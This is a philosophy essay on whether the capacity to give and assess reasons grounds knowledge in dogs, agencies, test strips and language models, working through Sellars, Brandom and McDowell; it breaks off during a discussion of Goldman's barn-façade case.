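# Taking part in giving and assessing reasons as a criterion for knowledge in animals, groups and machines

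## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how they come by it. Most of its examples concern one adult human being and one fact, but people also say that dogs, governments and, since chatbots became common, language models know things. A *knowledge attribution* is a judgment that someone or something knows a given proposition to be true. On one proposal, whether such an attribution is correct depends on whether the candidate can take part in giving and assessing reasons, and not on what it is made of or how it works inside. Taking part means making claims, answering for them when challenged, and changing them when the evidence changes. The idea draws on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who treated knowledge as a standing among people who give one another reasons.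 Philosophers now debate the proposal mainly in connection with language models.

Someone has picked a death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) and is thinking of eating it. The sentence "this mushroom is poisonous" is true, and the picker could get it, or something that amounts to it, in several ways. For example, a botanist who specialises in fungi could examine the mushroom and ask where it grew.

A test strip could do the job with chemistry. *Lateral flow immunoassay (LFIA) for the detection of lethal amatoxins from mushrooms* (Bever, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes one for amatoxins, the mushroom toxins that cause the most deaths. The user swirls a piece of mushroom in a salt solution and puts a little of the liquid on the strip, where gold-labelled antibodies travel towards a test line. If the liquid contains enough amatoxins, they bind to the antibodies and the line doesn't appear. The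 test takes about ten minutes. Across 110 wild mushrooms, the strip identified all six species known to contain amatoxins. Poisonous mushrooms with other toxins tested negative, so the strip detects amatoxins rather than poisonousness in general, and a person has to infer from a missing line that the mushroom is poisonous.

A dog could presumably learn to find death caps by smell. In *On the trail of a critically endangered fungus*, a dog trained for nine months on the odour of a different, rare fungus found it faster and more often than a human surveyor did.

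Or the picker could consult a public health agency. The British Columbia Centre for Disease Control (BCCDC) keeps a public *Death cap Mushroom Map*. Professionals verify the sightings from photographs and specimens, and mycologists review the data every year. In Yunnan, China, according to *A network system for the prevention and treatment of mushroom poisoning*, doctors record the patient's symptoms, disease-control staff collect and photograph the mushrooms, mycologists provisionally identify them from the pictures, and a national institute confirms the species by molecular methods. Nobody in that chain needs to hold all the grounds for the final identification.

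Finally, a language model could produce the sentence in reply to a description or a photograph. Nobody should rely on such software to decide whether to eat a mushroom or call a doctor. The review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* describes smartphone apps for recognising mushrooms as too inaccurate for safe use, and notes that the French agency ANSES advises against eating any mushroom that only an app has identified. But those are recognition apps, and error rates change between generations of software. Suppose that the model is right about this mushroom and as dependable about mushrooms in general as the botanist. Does it know that the mushroom is poisonous?

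Most people would say that the botanist knows and the strip does not. The dog, the agency and the model are harder to judge, and a good record of accuracy won't settle the question, since all of them could have one. Suppose instead that the picker asks, "How do you know?" The botanist can point to the white gills and the sac at the foot of the stem. The agency can produce its records, and can publish a correction if it has misidentified a specimen. The strip and the dog cannot reply. The model can reply at any length, and the dispute is about how much its reply should count in deciding whether it knows.

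### Standard accounts of knowledge

The usual starting point is the justified-true-belief account, on which a subject S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as calling a coin toss correctly with no basis at all. Textbooks describe the account as traditional, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the people who spelled it out were mostly its twentieth-century critics.

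The best known of those attackers is the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who imagined in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without realising it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for believing it, yet he does not know it. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, but none has won general acceptance.

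Smith's case is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain knowledge by the giving of reasons. He would do very well in an exchange of reasons, because he can cite the president and the coins, and perhaps nobody in the room could fault him. So being good at giving reasons is not enough to know a particular fact.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. *Internalists* hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the subject, which on one common version means what the subject can find by introspection. *Externalists* allow other facts to count, including facts the subject is unaware of, such as how often the process behind the belief gets things right. Neither camp usually requires the subject to have gone through an argument. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they have never tried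 to justify the belief and would be at a loss if asked to.

Having good reasons for a belief is also different from holding it because of them. In the same entry's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. *Basing* is the relation between a belief and the reasons that actually produce or sustain it, and Ingrid's belief is not based on the good evidence. This is a problem for any test that relies only on the reasons a speaker offers, because Ingrid could recite that evidence if asked.

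*Reliabilism* is the main externalist account. In a simple version, S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* names Frank Ramsey as a forerunner. In work published posthumously in 1931, he held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. One attraction of reliabilism is that it allows animals to have knowledge. The American philosopher Fred Dretske, quoted in an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry on knowledge, wanted to allow that "animals (a frog, rat, ape, or my dog) could know things" without crediting them with sophisticated intellectual operations. The mushroom dog counts as knowing on this account, provided that it has beliefs. The strip still does not, because it has no beliefs.

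### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide its training into two stages. In *pretraining*, the network receives a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Posttraining* then adapts it using curated examples of requests and responses, and people's rankings of responses by how helpful, honest or harmless they are. The most advanced models go through a further stage that teaches them to write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer. A trace reads like a statement of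 reasons, but whether the answer depends on it is disputed, and the same problem arises in Ingrid's case.

When someone uses the model, it computes probabilities for the next token, the software running it selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The weights ordinarily stay as they were after training. If the picker objects that the mushroom looks like an edible one, the objection is added to the text and can change the next reply, but it does not change the weights. Another user's conversation starts without the objection unless the developers have added some form of memory.

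How such a system was trained does not settle whether it knows anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system only predicts tokens and so cannot know anything. This inference ignores posttraining and confuses the system's training objective with a complete description of what it does. They are equally wary of inferring real competence from good performance, since a model can get answers right by exploiting shallow regularities or because the test items were in its training data.

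The definition of knowledge matters a great deal at this point. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, tried several on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Asked whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. One definition of knowledge they tested requires a true belief that coheres with everything else the believer accepts, and by that standard the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. By the justified-true-belief standard it did, because when asked to explain step by step it produced correct reasons. (Plenty of people who learned the same rule of thumb about mammals would fail the stricter test as well.)

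The same authors surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% yes. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The answers about "now" concern the models of 2024 and are now dated. The answers about non-human entities in general do not depend on any particular model, and they suggest that few specialists think knowledge requires being human.

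### The capacity and what it leaves out

*Normative epistemic agency* means the capacity that the botanist has and the strip lacks. It has four parts: making claims, answering for them, assessing the claims of others, and revising one's own in the light of reasons. Making a claim means putting something forward as true and so taking on a commitment, including a duty to defend it. Answering for a claim means meeting a challenge by justifying, correcting or withdrawing the claim.

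An argument over the mushroom involves all four. The botanist says it is a death cap, but a friend of the picker says it is a paddy straw mushroom, an edible species that people confuse with poisonous relatives of the death cap. The botanist treats the friend's claim as a serious possibility and takes a spore print, which should come out white for a death cap and pink for a paddy straw mushroom. If it comes out pink, she takes back what she said.

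"Answering for" a claim can mean producing a relevant reply when someone objects, which language models plainly do. It can also mean being a proper target of the objection, someone whom others may rightly hold to the claim. Much of the disagreement about whether language models take part in giving reasons arises because people who have only the first meaning in mind will find it obvious that they do, while people who have the second in mind may find it obvious that they do not.

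*Internal constitution* covers three things that the capacity is supposed to leave out. The first is material, such as brain tissue or silicon. The second is organisation, the way the parts work together to produce an answer. Two calculators can give the same answers although one works out each sum and the other looks it up in a stored table. The third is experience, whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Someone can think that one of these matters to knowledge and another doesn't. They may think that a lookup table is an obstacle to knowledge but silicon isn't, or they may accept any organisation as long as the system feels something.

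### Three strengths of the participation criterion

The *participation criterion* is the proposal that normative epistemic agency is what grounds attributions of knowledge and understanding. It comes in three strengths.

On the *sufficiency* reading, anything with the capacity to take part in giving and assessing reasons is a candidate knower, the sort of thing that can know. For one of its claims to count as knowledge, the claim must still be true, and the candidate must be entitled to it, which means having adequate reason or reliability for making it. Gettier's Smith shows that even this may not be enough for knowledge of a particular fact, but his case is consistent with the sufficiency reading because Smith is clearly a candidate knower.

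On the *necessity* reading, only something that can give and assess reasons can know anything. This reading excludes dogs and presumably human infants. It can still allow that people know five plus five is ten when they cannot justify it, because they can give reasons for plenty of other things. A necessity reading that required a defence of every belief would be much harder to maintain.

On the *evidential* reading, which is the most modest, taking part in giving reasons is a good sign that a system knows things, but something else makes it a knower, perhaps having beliefs that reliable processes produce. A system could in principle show every outward sign of being able to give reasons without being a knower, and a dog could be a knower without showing those signs.

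### The independence thesis

The *independence thesis* is that two systems equal in normative epistemic agency are equal as candidates for knowledge, whatever their internal makeup. Adult humans are candidates if anything is. So the thesis implies that a machine that fully matched an adult human in this agency would be a candidate too, and that we would not need to investigate its circuits or feelings to establish this.

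If, for simplicity, the capacity is treated as all or nothing, and it is both sufficient and necessary for being a candidate for knowledge, the independence thesis follows, because two systems that have the capacity are both candidates and two that lack it are both excluded. If the capacity is only sufficient, two systems that lack it may still differ in whether they are candidates. Neither the dog nor the strip makes claims or answers for them, so neither has any normative epistemic agency, and the thesis read literally makes them equal as candidates for knowledge. Anyone who thinks that the dog is better placed than the strip must either restrict the thesis to systems that take part in giving reasons or reject it. The evidential reading does not support the thesis, because two systems can show the same signs of the capacity when only one of them has it.

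Defenders and critics often argue about different strengths of the participation criterion. Dretske's dog is an objection to the claim that participation is necessary for knowledge, and somebody who holds only that it suffices can accept the objection. Pointing out how well a language model revises its answers under questioning does not answer Dretske. Other critics leave the criterion alone and dispute who meets it. *The Testimony Gap* follows Brandom in treating assertion as an action, and concludes that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from Brandom's notion of *scorekeeping*, keeping track of what oneself and others are committed and entitled to. It concludes that algorithms produce outputs that set people scorekeeping, but the algorithms do no scorekeeping themselves. Both papers could be right about machines and the criterion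 could still be true at full strength, though fewer things would meet it than its defenders hoped. An opponent who says that a machine cannot know because it feels nothing disputes sufficiency and the independence thesis, and would still object if the machine met every condition that Brandom's followers set.

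## Knowledge as a standing among people who give reasons

### Sellars and the space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars reaches his view of knowledge by asking when a report of an observation expresses it. Suppose someone looks at a leaf in daylight and says "This is green." For her remark to express knowledge, Sellars requires more than a settled tendency to say this on looking at green things in standard conditions. A thermometer has settled tendencies too. He adds two conditions. Her remark must have authority, meaning that a listener can infer from it that something green is there. She must also recognise this authority, so she has to know that remarks like hers, made in standard conditions, are reliable signs of green things. To know that, she needs some idea of what it is to report a colour and of when people can tell colours by looking.

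So nobody can know by observation that a leaf is green without knowing many other things. This seems to start a regress. To know that her colour reports are reliable, an observer would need earlier observations in which they turned out right, but those observations would have required the same knowledge, and so on. Sellars replies that the objection misunderstands what people do when they say that someone knows something. In section 36 of the essay, he writes that they are placing that person's state in the "logical space of reasons" rather than "giving an empirical description" of it. This space has to do with defending one's claims and being able to defend them.

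The *space of reasons* is an image for the network of justifying relations among claims. A claim's position in it consists of what would justify the claim and what the claim would justify. The regress stops because the speaker only has to be able to justify her reports now. She can cite past occasions, which she must now remember as occasions when the thing in front of her really was green, but she need not have known this at the time. As a child she may have said "This is green" for years out of habit. Remembering in this way is odd but possible, since adults often recall a scene from childhood and understand only later what was going on in it.

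Debt is a useful comparison. If a woman owes her brother £500, that is a fact about her, but nobody could discover it by examining her body or the banknotes he handed her, since the money could have been a gift. The debt consists largely in what he may demand and what she must do or say in response.

Brandom's colleague John McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, finds Sellars's phrase about empirical description unfortunate. It is a fact that someone knows the leaf is green, and other people can find this out from experience, so there is no obvious reason not to call a statement of it a description. He takes Sellars to be contrasting the space of reasons with the kind of description natural science gives. Near the start of his own essay, Sellars says that nobody can analyse facts about knowledge "without remainder" into facts of other kinds, including facts about behaviour.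 With McDowell's correction, the claim is that listing facts about someone's brain and behaviour does not amount to saying that she knows something if the list leaves out what would justify what.

If saying that something knows does not describe its tissue or circuits, then nothing in the attribution appears to restrict it to human beings. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, similarly separates three questions. Psychologists ask how people and animals manage to think. Researchers in artificial intelligence ask which abilities engineers could build that would together amount to thinking, a question that does not depend on how any organism does it. Philosophers ask what counts as thinking at all. Brandom hopes that his approach will help with the prospects of "artificial sapience", meaning conceptual understanding, in computers that he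 assumes feel nothing because they are not alive.

That knowledge is a standing does not mean that anything could have it. Being married is a legal standing that no doctor could detect, yet only living human beings can marry. Knowledge might also be restricted to certain kinds of things, and Sellars thought it was. McDowell points out that Sellars introduces the space of reasons as a space of speakers, and that he held all awareness of facts and kinds to be "a linguistic affair". On this view, only things that can say something and justify it could have knowledge, and which things those are depends largely on what saying something involves.

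### Commitment, entitlement and the score

Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, starts from what people do when they ask one another for reasons. They treat each other as having claimed things, and as having or lacking the right to claim them. The space of reasons is an abstraction from these practices. Commitments and entitlements would not exist without people who take such attitudes, and in his words are not "part of the furniture of the prehuman world".

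A speaker who makes a claim is committed to whatever follows from it, whether or not she has noticed. Someone who says that a bridge is closed to all vehicles is committed to its being closed to buses, and if she then waits for a bus to cross it, other people can point this out. She might be entitled to the claim because she read the council's notice or stood in front of the barrier. For Brandom, it must always make sense to ask whether a speaker is entitled to a commitment, and entitlement to one commitment must be able to carry over to another. Claims can then both need reasons and serve as reasons.

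Two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People who contradict themselves are still committed to both claims and can be held to each, but they aren't entitled to either until they give one up.

In scorekeeping, each participant keeps her own tally of everyone's commitments and entitlements and updates it whenever somebody speaks. The tallies can differ because people begin with different beliefs about the world, and there is no official tally. Brandom says he does not mean to privilege the community over its members.

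Listeners normally assume that a speaker is entitled to a claim unless they have some reason not to. The duty to justify the claim becomes pressing only when someone challenges it. The speaker can then offer another claim from which the challenged one follows, or refer the challenger to someone else who made the same claim. Some default of this kind seems unavoidable, because if every claim needed a stated reason before anyone could accept it, that reason would need one too, and no claim could ever be accepted.

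Some doubt that these notions are clear enough to build on. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, but Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right. It fails in at least one respect, because people are ordinarily permitted to do what they are obliged to do, whereas speakers are often committed to claims they are not entitled to. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a normative notion. If he is right, being committed to the consequences of a claim might mean only that they follow from it, and a speaker could be committed in that sense without being obliged to defend the claim to anyone.

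### Three attitudes in calling someone a knower

Brandom uses these terms to explain what one person is doing when she says that another knows something. He keeps the justified-true-belief account but turns each of its conditions into an attitude of the person making the assessment. For the belief condition, she attributes a commitment to the other person. For the justification condition, she attributes an entitlement to that commitment. For the truth condition, she attributes nothing further but undertakes the same commitment herself, because on this view taking someone's belief to be true is agreeing with it.

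His example is a visitor in a darkened room who seems to see a candle ten feet away. The assessor knows there is a mirror five feet in front of the visitor and no candle behind it. She can count the visitor as committed to the claim that there is a candle ten feet away, and as entitled to it, since anyone would have thought the same. But she does not accept the claim herself, so she does not count the visitor as knowing it.

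Brandom denies that knowledge is whatever an assessor decides it is. An assessor who endorses a false claim has made a mistake, and people with other tallies can tell her so. He thinks that people's commitments are views of a single world because people compare and correct them. A critic could reply that he has explained what people do when they *take* someone to know, but not when they are right. Brandom would presumably say that anyone who answers that question does so by making claims from her own tally. The participation criterion concerns what makes attributions of knowledge correct, so it needs some answer here, and the three attitudes alone do not supply it.

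### One conversation as a score sheet

Suppose that Alice tells Bob in the morning that it will rain this afternoon. Bob asks how she knows, and she says that she saw the forecast. He objects that the sky is clear and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. She grants both points, but says that the forecast included a satellite picture of rain clouds moving quickly towards them. Bob is persuaded, and he tells Carol that they should call off the barbecue. This is how Bob might keep the score:

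| After this move | Alice's commitments | Is Alice entitled to "it will rain"? | Bob's own commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice makes her claim | It will rain | Yes, by default | None yet about the afternoon |
| Alice cites the forecast | Also: the forecast predicted rain | Yes, because of the forecast | No change |
| Bob objects | No change | In doubt | The sky is clear; forecasts are sometimes wrong |
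| Alice replies | Also: both of Bob's points; clouds are coming this way | Yes, because of the picture | No change |
| Bob accepts her claim | No change | Yes | Also: it will rain |
| Bob speaks to Carol | No change | Yes | Also: they should call off the barbecue |

Throughout the exchange, Alice is committed to her claim that it will rain, and she could give up that commitment only by taking the claim back. Bob's objection puts only her entitlement to the claim in doubt. A clear sky is some evidence that the afternoon will be dry, while the fact that forecasts can be wrong is not evidence about the weather and only weakens the reason she gave. Both points are compatible with rain, so Alice can accept them without contradicting herself.

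When Bob accepts the claim that it will rain that afternoon, he counts Alice as knowing it. Before then, he could have called her belief reasonable, but he had not endorsed it. If the afternoon turns out dry, he will stop saying that she knew, though he may still think she was entitled to expect rain.

In this example Alice's entitlement comes into doubt and then recovers, as happens in most ordinary arguments. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that Brandom's theory cannot allow for the recovery. In his example, we conclude that Tweety can fly when we learn that it is a bird, give this up when we learn that it is a penguin, and could take it up again on learning that it has a jetpack. By the definition of incompatibility, if being a penguin is incompatible with being able to fly, anyone committed to Tweety's being a penguin cannot be entitled to say that it can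 fly. The jetpack doesn't change this, because Tweety is still a penguin. One could reply that being a penguin only makes flying unlikely and was never strictly incompatible with it. Bob's objection is of this milder kind, which is why the score sheet works. But a theory of scorekeeping meant to cover revision in the light of reasons also needs rules for cases like Tweety's.

Carol did not hear the exchange. If she asks why they should call off the barbecue, Bob can say that Alice told him it would rain, and leave Alice to answer further questions. His conclusion combines Alice's claim with the plan for a barbecue, which Alice may not know about. Carol can also combine the claim with her own beliefs. If she has left washing on the line, she may conclude that she should bring it in. If Alice later withdraws the claim, Bob loses the entitlement he got from her, but he remains committed to the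 claim until he withdraws it too.

Carol's tally may differ from Bob's. Perhaps she knows that Alice was watching a recording of last week's forecast. She can grant that Alice had no reason to suspect this and still refuse to treat Alice's claim as a reason to expect rain. Suppose Carol has also seen on the weather radar that rain is coming. She then holds all three attitudes, since she attributes the commitment and the entitlement to Alice and agrees that it will rain. But Alice does not seem to know that it will rain. Like Gettier's Smith, she has a respectable reason for a true conclusion, but the reason has nothing to do with why the conclusion is true.

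Brandom addresses such cases in a footnote, where he says that an assessor may find a justification inadequate for knowledge if it depends on a false premise, even though the speaker was entitled to that premise. Carol could not use last week's forecast as a reason of her own. This is plausible, but it adds a condition on the entitlement, which he only sketches.

### What it takes to understand a claim

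This scoring applies to Alice only if she understands what she is saying. Brandom compares a twenty-month-old boy who says "The house is on fire" with his seven-year-old sister saying the same words. The boy has not made a claim, because he doesn't know what he would be committing himself to. His sister knows that if the house is on fire, the family is in danger and should get out, and that smoke and flames in the kitchen would be evidence of a fire. She can be right or wrong about the house, and her parents can ask her how she knows.

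On this account, grasping a concept is a practical ability to tell what follows from applying it, what would support applying it, and what applying it rules out. For the concept of rain, this includes being able to tell that rain will wet the ground, that dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, and that a rainy afternoon will not be completely dry. The ability need only be rough, so the sister can grasp the concept of fire even though she could not define combustion and probably has false beliefs about how fires spread.

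In his 2018 lectures, Brandom distinguishes this ability from mere sorting. In one example, a wand lights up whenever someone points it at a "grivey" thing. Its user can establish that doorknobs and cats are grivey while windowshades and dogs are not, and she may never make a mistake, but she has no idea what she has found out. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are equally uninformative until she learns that the owner put red on the boxes to throw away, green on those to keep and yellow on those still to be sorted. The stickers then describe the boxes, because something follows from each colour.

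The circumstances in which people may apply a concept matter, and so do the consequences of applying it. Brandom considers the sentences "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". A speaker is entitled to both in much the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning will not strike him dead in the next minute.

In his view, it makes no difference whether the ability to sort is inborn or trained, or whether it picks out simple features or complicated combinations of them. A device that had learned from thousands of photographs to separate death caps from paddy straw mushrooms would still only be labelling them if it drew no conclusions from the label. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things would not be describing them either.

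The account can require reasons without demanding one for every piece of knowledge. Brandom accepts that people often know things they cannot give a reason for. He rejects the further conclusion, which he attributes to "gonzo" externalists, that reasons have nothing to do with knowledge in general. A creature that could never tell what was a reason for what would have no beliefs, and on the standard accounts knowledge requires belief.

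### McDowell's objection

Brandom worked out the three attitudes in a commentary on McDowell's paper "Knowledge and the Internal" and offered them as a friendly amendment, which McDowell did not accept. Both reject the picture in which a person secures her justification by herself and whether her belief is true is a separate matter that depends on the world, since to be justified in believing something is to be justified in taking it to be true. They disagree about whether any justification is good enough to guarantee truth. Brandom says that none is, and that sceptics go wrong only in demanding one. McDowell thinks that people have such a justification whenever they see how things are.

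Alice looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. Nobody can see that it is raining unless it is, so if her reason for believing it is that she sees it, that reason rules out her belief being false. An assessor who grants her this reason has agreed that it is raining and has no separate third attitude to add. Alice's own position includes both justification and truth, so there is no need to divide them between her and the assessor.

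The visitor with the mirror is an obvious problem case, since everything seems to the visitor just as it would if there were a candle ten feet away. McDowell answers that the visitor only seems to see one. The visitor is not to blame for the mistake, but lacks the justification that someone facing a real candle has. The two cannot tell their situations apart, but this does not show that they have the same reason. In a passage that Brandom quotes, McDowell rejects the assumption that people should be able to reach a perfect standing in the space of reasons "without needing the world to do us any favors".

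Brandom's division makes it easy to explain why the visitor's belief was reasonable, because someone who attributes the entitlement need not share the belief. It also suits the forecast, since nobody can see in the morning that it will rain in the afternoon, and the clouds in the satellite picture could still break up on the way. The choice is harder for ordinary perception. Both philosophers can say that the visitor was reasonable, was wrong and did not know. They still disagree about whether the visitor has the same justification as someone looking at a candle, and the example doesn't settle that.

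They also disagree about whether the knower has to be aware of her own authority. Sellars required this, but Brandom thinks it is too much to ask. Someone who reliably reports candles in dark rooms can be entitled to her report even if she cannot cite her reliability, as long as somebody else can. When she comes to believe, without working it out, that there is a lighted candle in a darkened room, an assessor who treats her as reliable infers that there probably is one. She need not be able to draw this inference herself.

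McDowell replies that Brandom misreads the image of the space of reasons by assuming that every relation in it is an inference from one claim to another. On that assumption, a woman who cites her own reliability would be arguing from "I am inclined to say that this is green" to "This is green", and would no longer be reporting what she sees. But Sellars allowed claims to support one another in another way. If she says "This is a good light for telling colours", she helps to show that she is entitled to her report, even though she did not infer the leaf's colour from the light. Her observation presupposes her knowledge of the light and of her own eyesight. So she can be aware of her authority as she looks without arguing for what she reports. The text supports this reading of Sellars, since he says outright that the speaker must know that her reports are reliable. But Brandom's candle reporter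 is a reason to doubt that Sellars was right to require this.

A third difference concerns experience. According to McDowell (2019) in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, Brandom understands observation as a reliable disposition to respond to things by making claims about them. On this view, sensory consciousness is only a detail of the mechanism by which human beings do this. Philosophers like to cite chicken-sexers, who according to folklore can tell male chicks from females without any experience that shows them the difference. McDowell objects that Sellars spent much of the essay explaining how experiences can themselves contain claims, so that someone to whom a leaf looks green is already in a state that represents it as green. He discusses only what Sellars meant, and expressly sets aside whether Brandom's own project could succeed. *A myth to kill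 a myth* argues against McDowell's interpretation of the essay by comparing it with Brandom's.

### The consequences for a non-human candidate

Suppose a machine with a camera reports the weather very reliably but has no experiences. Suppose also, though this is disputed, that it can undertake commitments, and that it can tell what follows from "it is raining", what supports it and what it excludes. Brandom's account requires nothing more of the machine for knowledge. People who have checked its record can treat it as entitled to its reports, even if it cannot cite the record itself, and when they agree that it is raining, they can say that the machine knows.

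On McDowell's reading of Sellars, the machine would also have to be aware of its own authority. It might meet this demand, since a machine could in principle keep track of how often it is right and in what light. Its lack of experience is a more serious problem. If nothing ever looks any way to the machine, then, unlike Alice at the window, it does not have "I can see that it is raining" as a reason. It might still know about the rain by inference or from what others told it. But two candidates could then make the same reports and answer the same challenges equally well, while only one had the reason that McDowell thinks seeing provides. This challenges the independence thesis, even though McDowell accepts most of Sellars's picture. The challenge concerns only experience, so it gives no reason to care whether the candidate is made of cells or silicon, unless silicon turns out to be incapable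 of experience.

Brandom and McDowell also disagree about whether taking part in giving reasons is necessary for knowledge. Brandom holds that animals without language have no beliefs in the full sense, and so no knowledge. McDowell agrees that they are not in the space of reasons strictly speaking, because they cannot step back and ask whether a circumstance is a reason for what they are inclined to do. But he sees no need to deny that they know things, in a sense of "know" that Sellars's remark does not cover. If he is right, taking part in giving reasons could be necessary for the sort of knowledge Alice has but not for every sort.

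## Reliable response without reasons: instruments, parrots and animals

### The parrot and the thermometer

Suppose that Brandom's trained parrot squawks "That's red" in just the circumstances in which an English speaker would say this. The parrot and the speaker then detect red equally well. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom calls what they share a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to react differently to different conditions. Such dispositions are common. A thermometer has one, and so does a lump of iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry air.

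Reporting colours by looking requires a disposition of this kind. But on Brandom's reading of Sellars, an observation report also requires the ability to take up a position in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who says "That's red" undertakes a commitment and can tell, for example, that it rules out "That's green". The parrot does neither, so its squawk means nothing to the parrot. It can still mean something to the trainer, who infers that something red is nearby, much as a cook infers from a thermometer that the oven is hot enough.

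Sellars's story of a tie shop illustrates the difference between responding reliably to things and having reasons for what one says about them. John, who sells the ties, can tell green from blue. After someone installs electric lights, he finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John is as disposed as ever to call the tie green, but he no longer endorses the claim. A parrot trained on green things would go on saying "That's green" at the blue ties. Its trainer could presumably teach it to keep quiet under electric light, but that would only make its disposition more complicated. John has a reason for holding back, because he can say what is wrong with the light, and he can take the tie to the door to check.

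This account puts the parrot in the same class as thermostats and land mines. Brandom accepts that a parrot feels things and a thermostat doesn't, but thinks this makes no essential difference to knowledge. The example makes his view easy to accept, because the squawk is a trick whose only use to the bird is to earn rewards. It is less obvious that a tree means nothing to a parrot that returns to it after finding fruit there the day before.

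### What Brandom grants to reliabilism

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, a chapter of his book *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can usually tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds just by looking at them. She can't point to any feature that distinguishes them, and she doesn't trust her own eye, so she confirms each classification with a microscope and chemical tests before she publishes anything. Those who work with her have noticed over the years that her first impressions are nearly always right. When the tests confirm that a piece is Toltec, her colleagues can reasonably say that she already knew it was.

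Brandom accepts this verdict, and with it the reliabilist's point that a true belief can be knowledge even if the believer cannot justify it. But unlike the parrot, the expert understands what it is for a potsherd to be Toltec, and can say what would follow about the site where it was found. She can also give reasons for most of her other beliefs. And her record gives her colleagues a good reason to trust her impression of this potsherd, though she does not have that reason herself.

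He thinks that reliabilists make two errors when they generalise from such cases. The first is to suppose that the concept of reliability could entirely replace the concept of a good reason. He finds it strange but intelligible that people might form beliefs only when they thought they had justifications, but he doubts that a community whose members could never offer a reason would have beliefs at all. The second error is to suppose that reliability is simply a natural fact, so that a theory of knowledge based on it could ignore everyone's assessments and interests. He argues against this with an example about barns.

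Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, disputes a step in the first argument. Brandom infers that cases like the pottery expert's must be exceptional, since people can normally offer reasons for what they believe. But offering a reason is much easier than having a justification. In one of Zalabardo's examples, a man sees his neighbour drinking from a glass and believes that she is drinking water, because he thinks she never touches alcohol. She is drinking water, but she is a heavy drinker and this is her first glass of water in years. The man's reason is false, so it does not justify his belief. Other reasons fail to justify a belief because, though true, they don't support it, or because the believer got them from tea leaves. So even if nearly everyone can offer a reason for nearly everything they believe, reliability might still have to account for knowledge in a great many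 cases.

Suppose we change the pottery case so that the expert is convinced she goes by the colour of the glaze, when she is in fact responding to the thickness of the clay. If someone asks how she knows, she answers at once, but wrongly. If the original expert knows that the piece is Toltec, this one presumably does too. She forms her belief well but has a bad reason for it, unlike Ingrid, who had good reasons but formed her belief badly when she ignored good evidence about a neighbourhood and believed a black cat. A whole profession could be like this expert, with its members exchanging reasons that have nothing to do with why they are right. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that the reasons people exchange turn their true beliefs into knowledge.

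Zalabardo says that his criticism does not affect Brandom's claim about belief, though he rejects that claim elsewhere. He holds that the concept of belief belongs to a practice in which people use sentences of their language to label the mental states of others, and that the rules of this practice do not require the others to give reasons. If he is right, someone could presumably label a dog's state with the sentence "The ball is under the sofa" and mean it literally.

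### Counting barns

In 1976 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a man who looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of façades that look just like barns from where he stands. Goldman expected readers to agree that the man does not know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a façade. Brandom agrees that the façades matter, although they do not affect what the man sees or how he forms his belief. He then asks how far away a façade can be and still matter.

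In his version, Barn Façade County has one real barn and 999 façades. The other 99 counties in its state have only real barns. The rest of the country is as full of façades as Barn Façade County, but in the world as a whole, most things that look like barns are real. The table assumes that each of the fifty states has a hundred counties, that each county has 1,000 things that look like barns, and that other countries have 95 million barns and no façades.

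| Region | Things that look like barns | Real barns | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The county | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The state | 100,000 | 99,001 | 99.0% |
| The country | 5,000,000 | 103,901 | 2.1% |
| The world | 100,000,000 | 95,103,901 | 95.1% |

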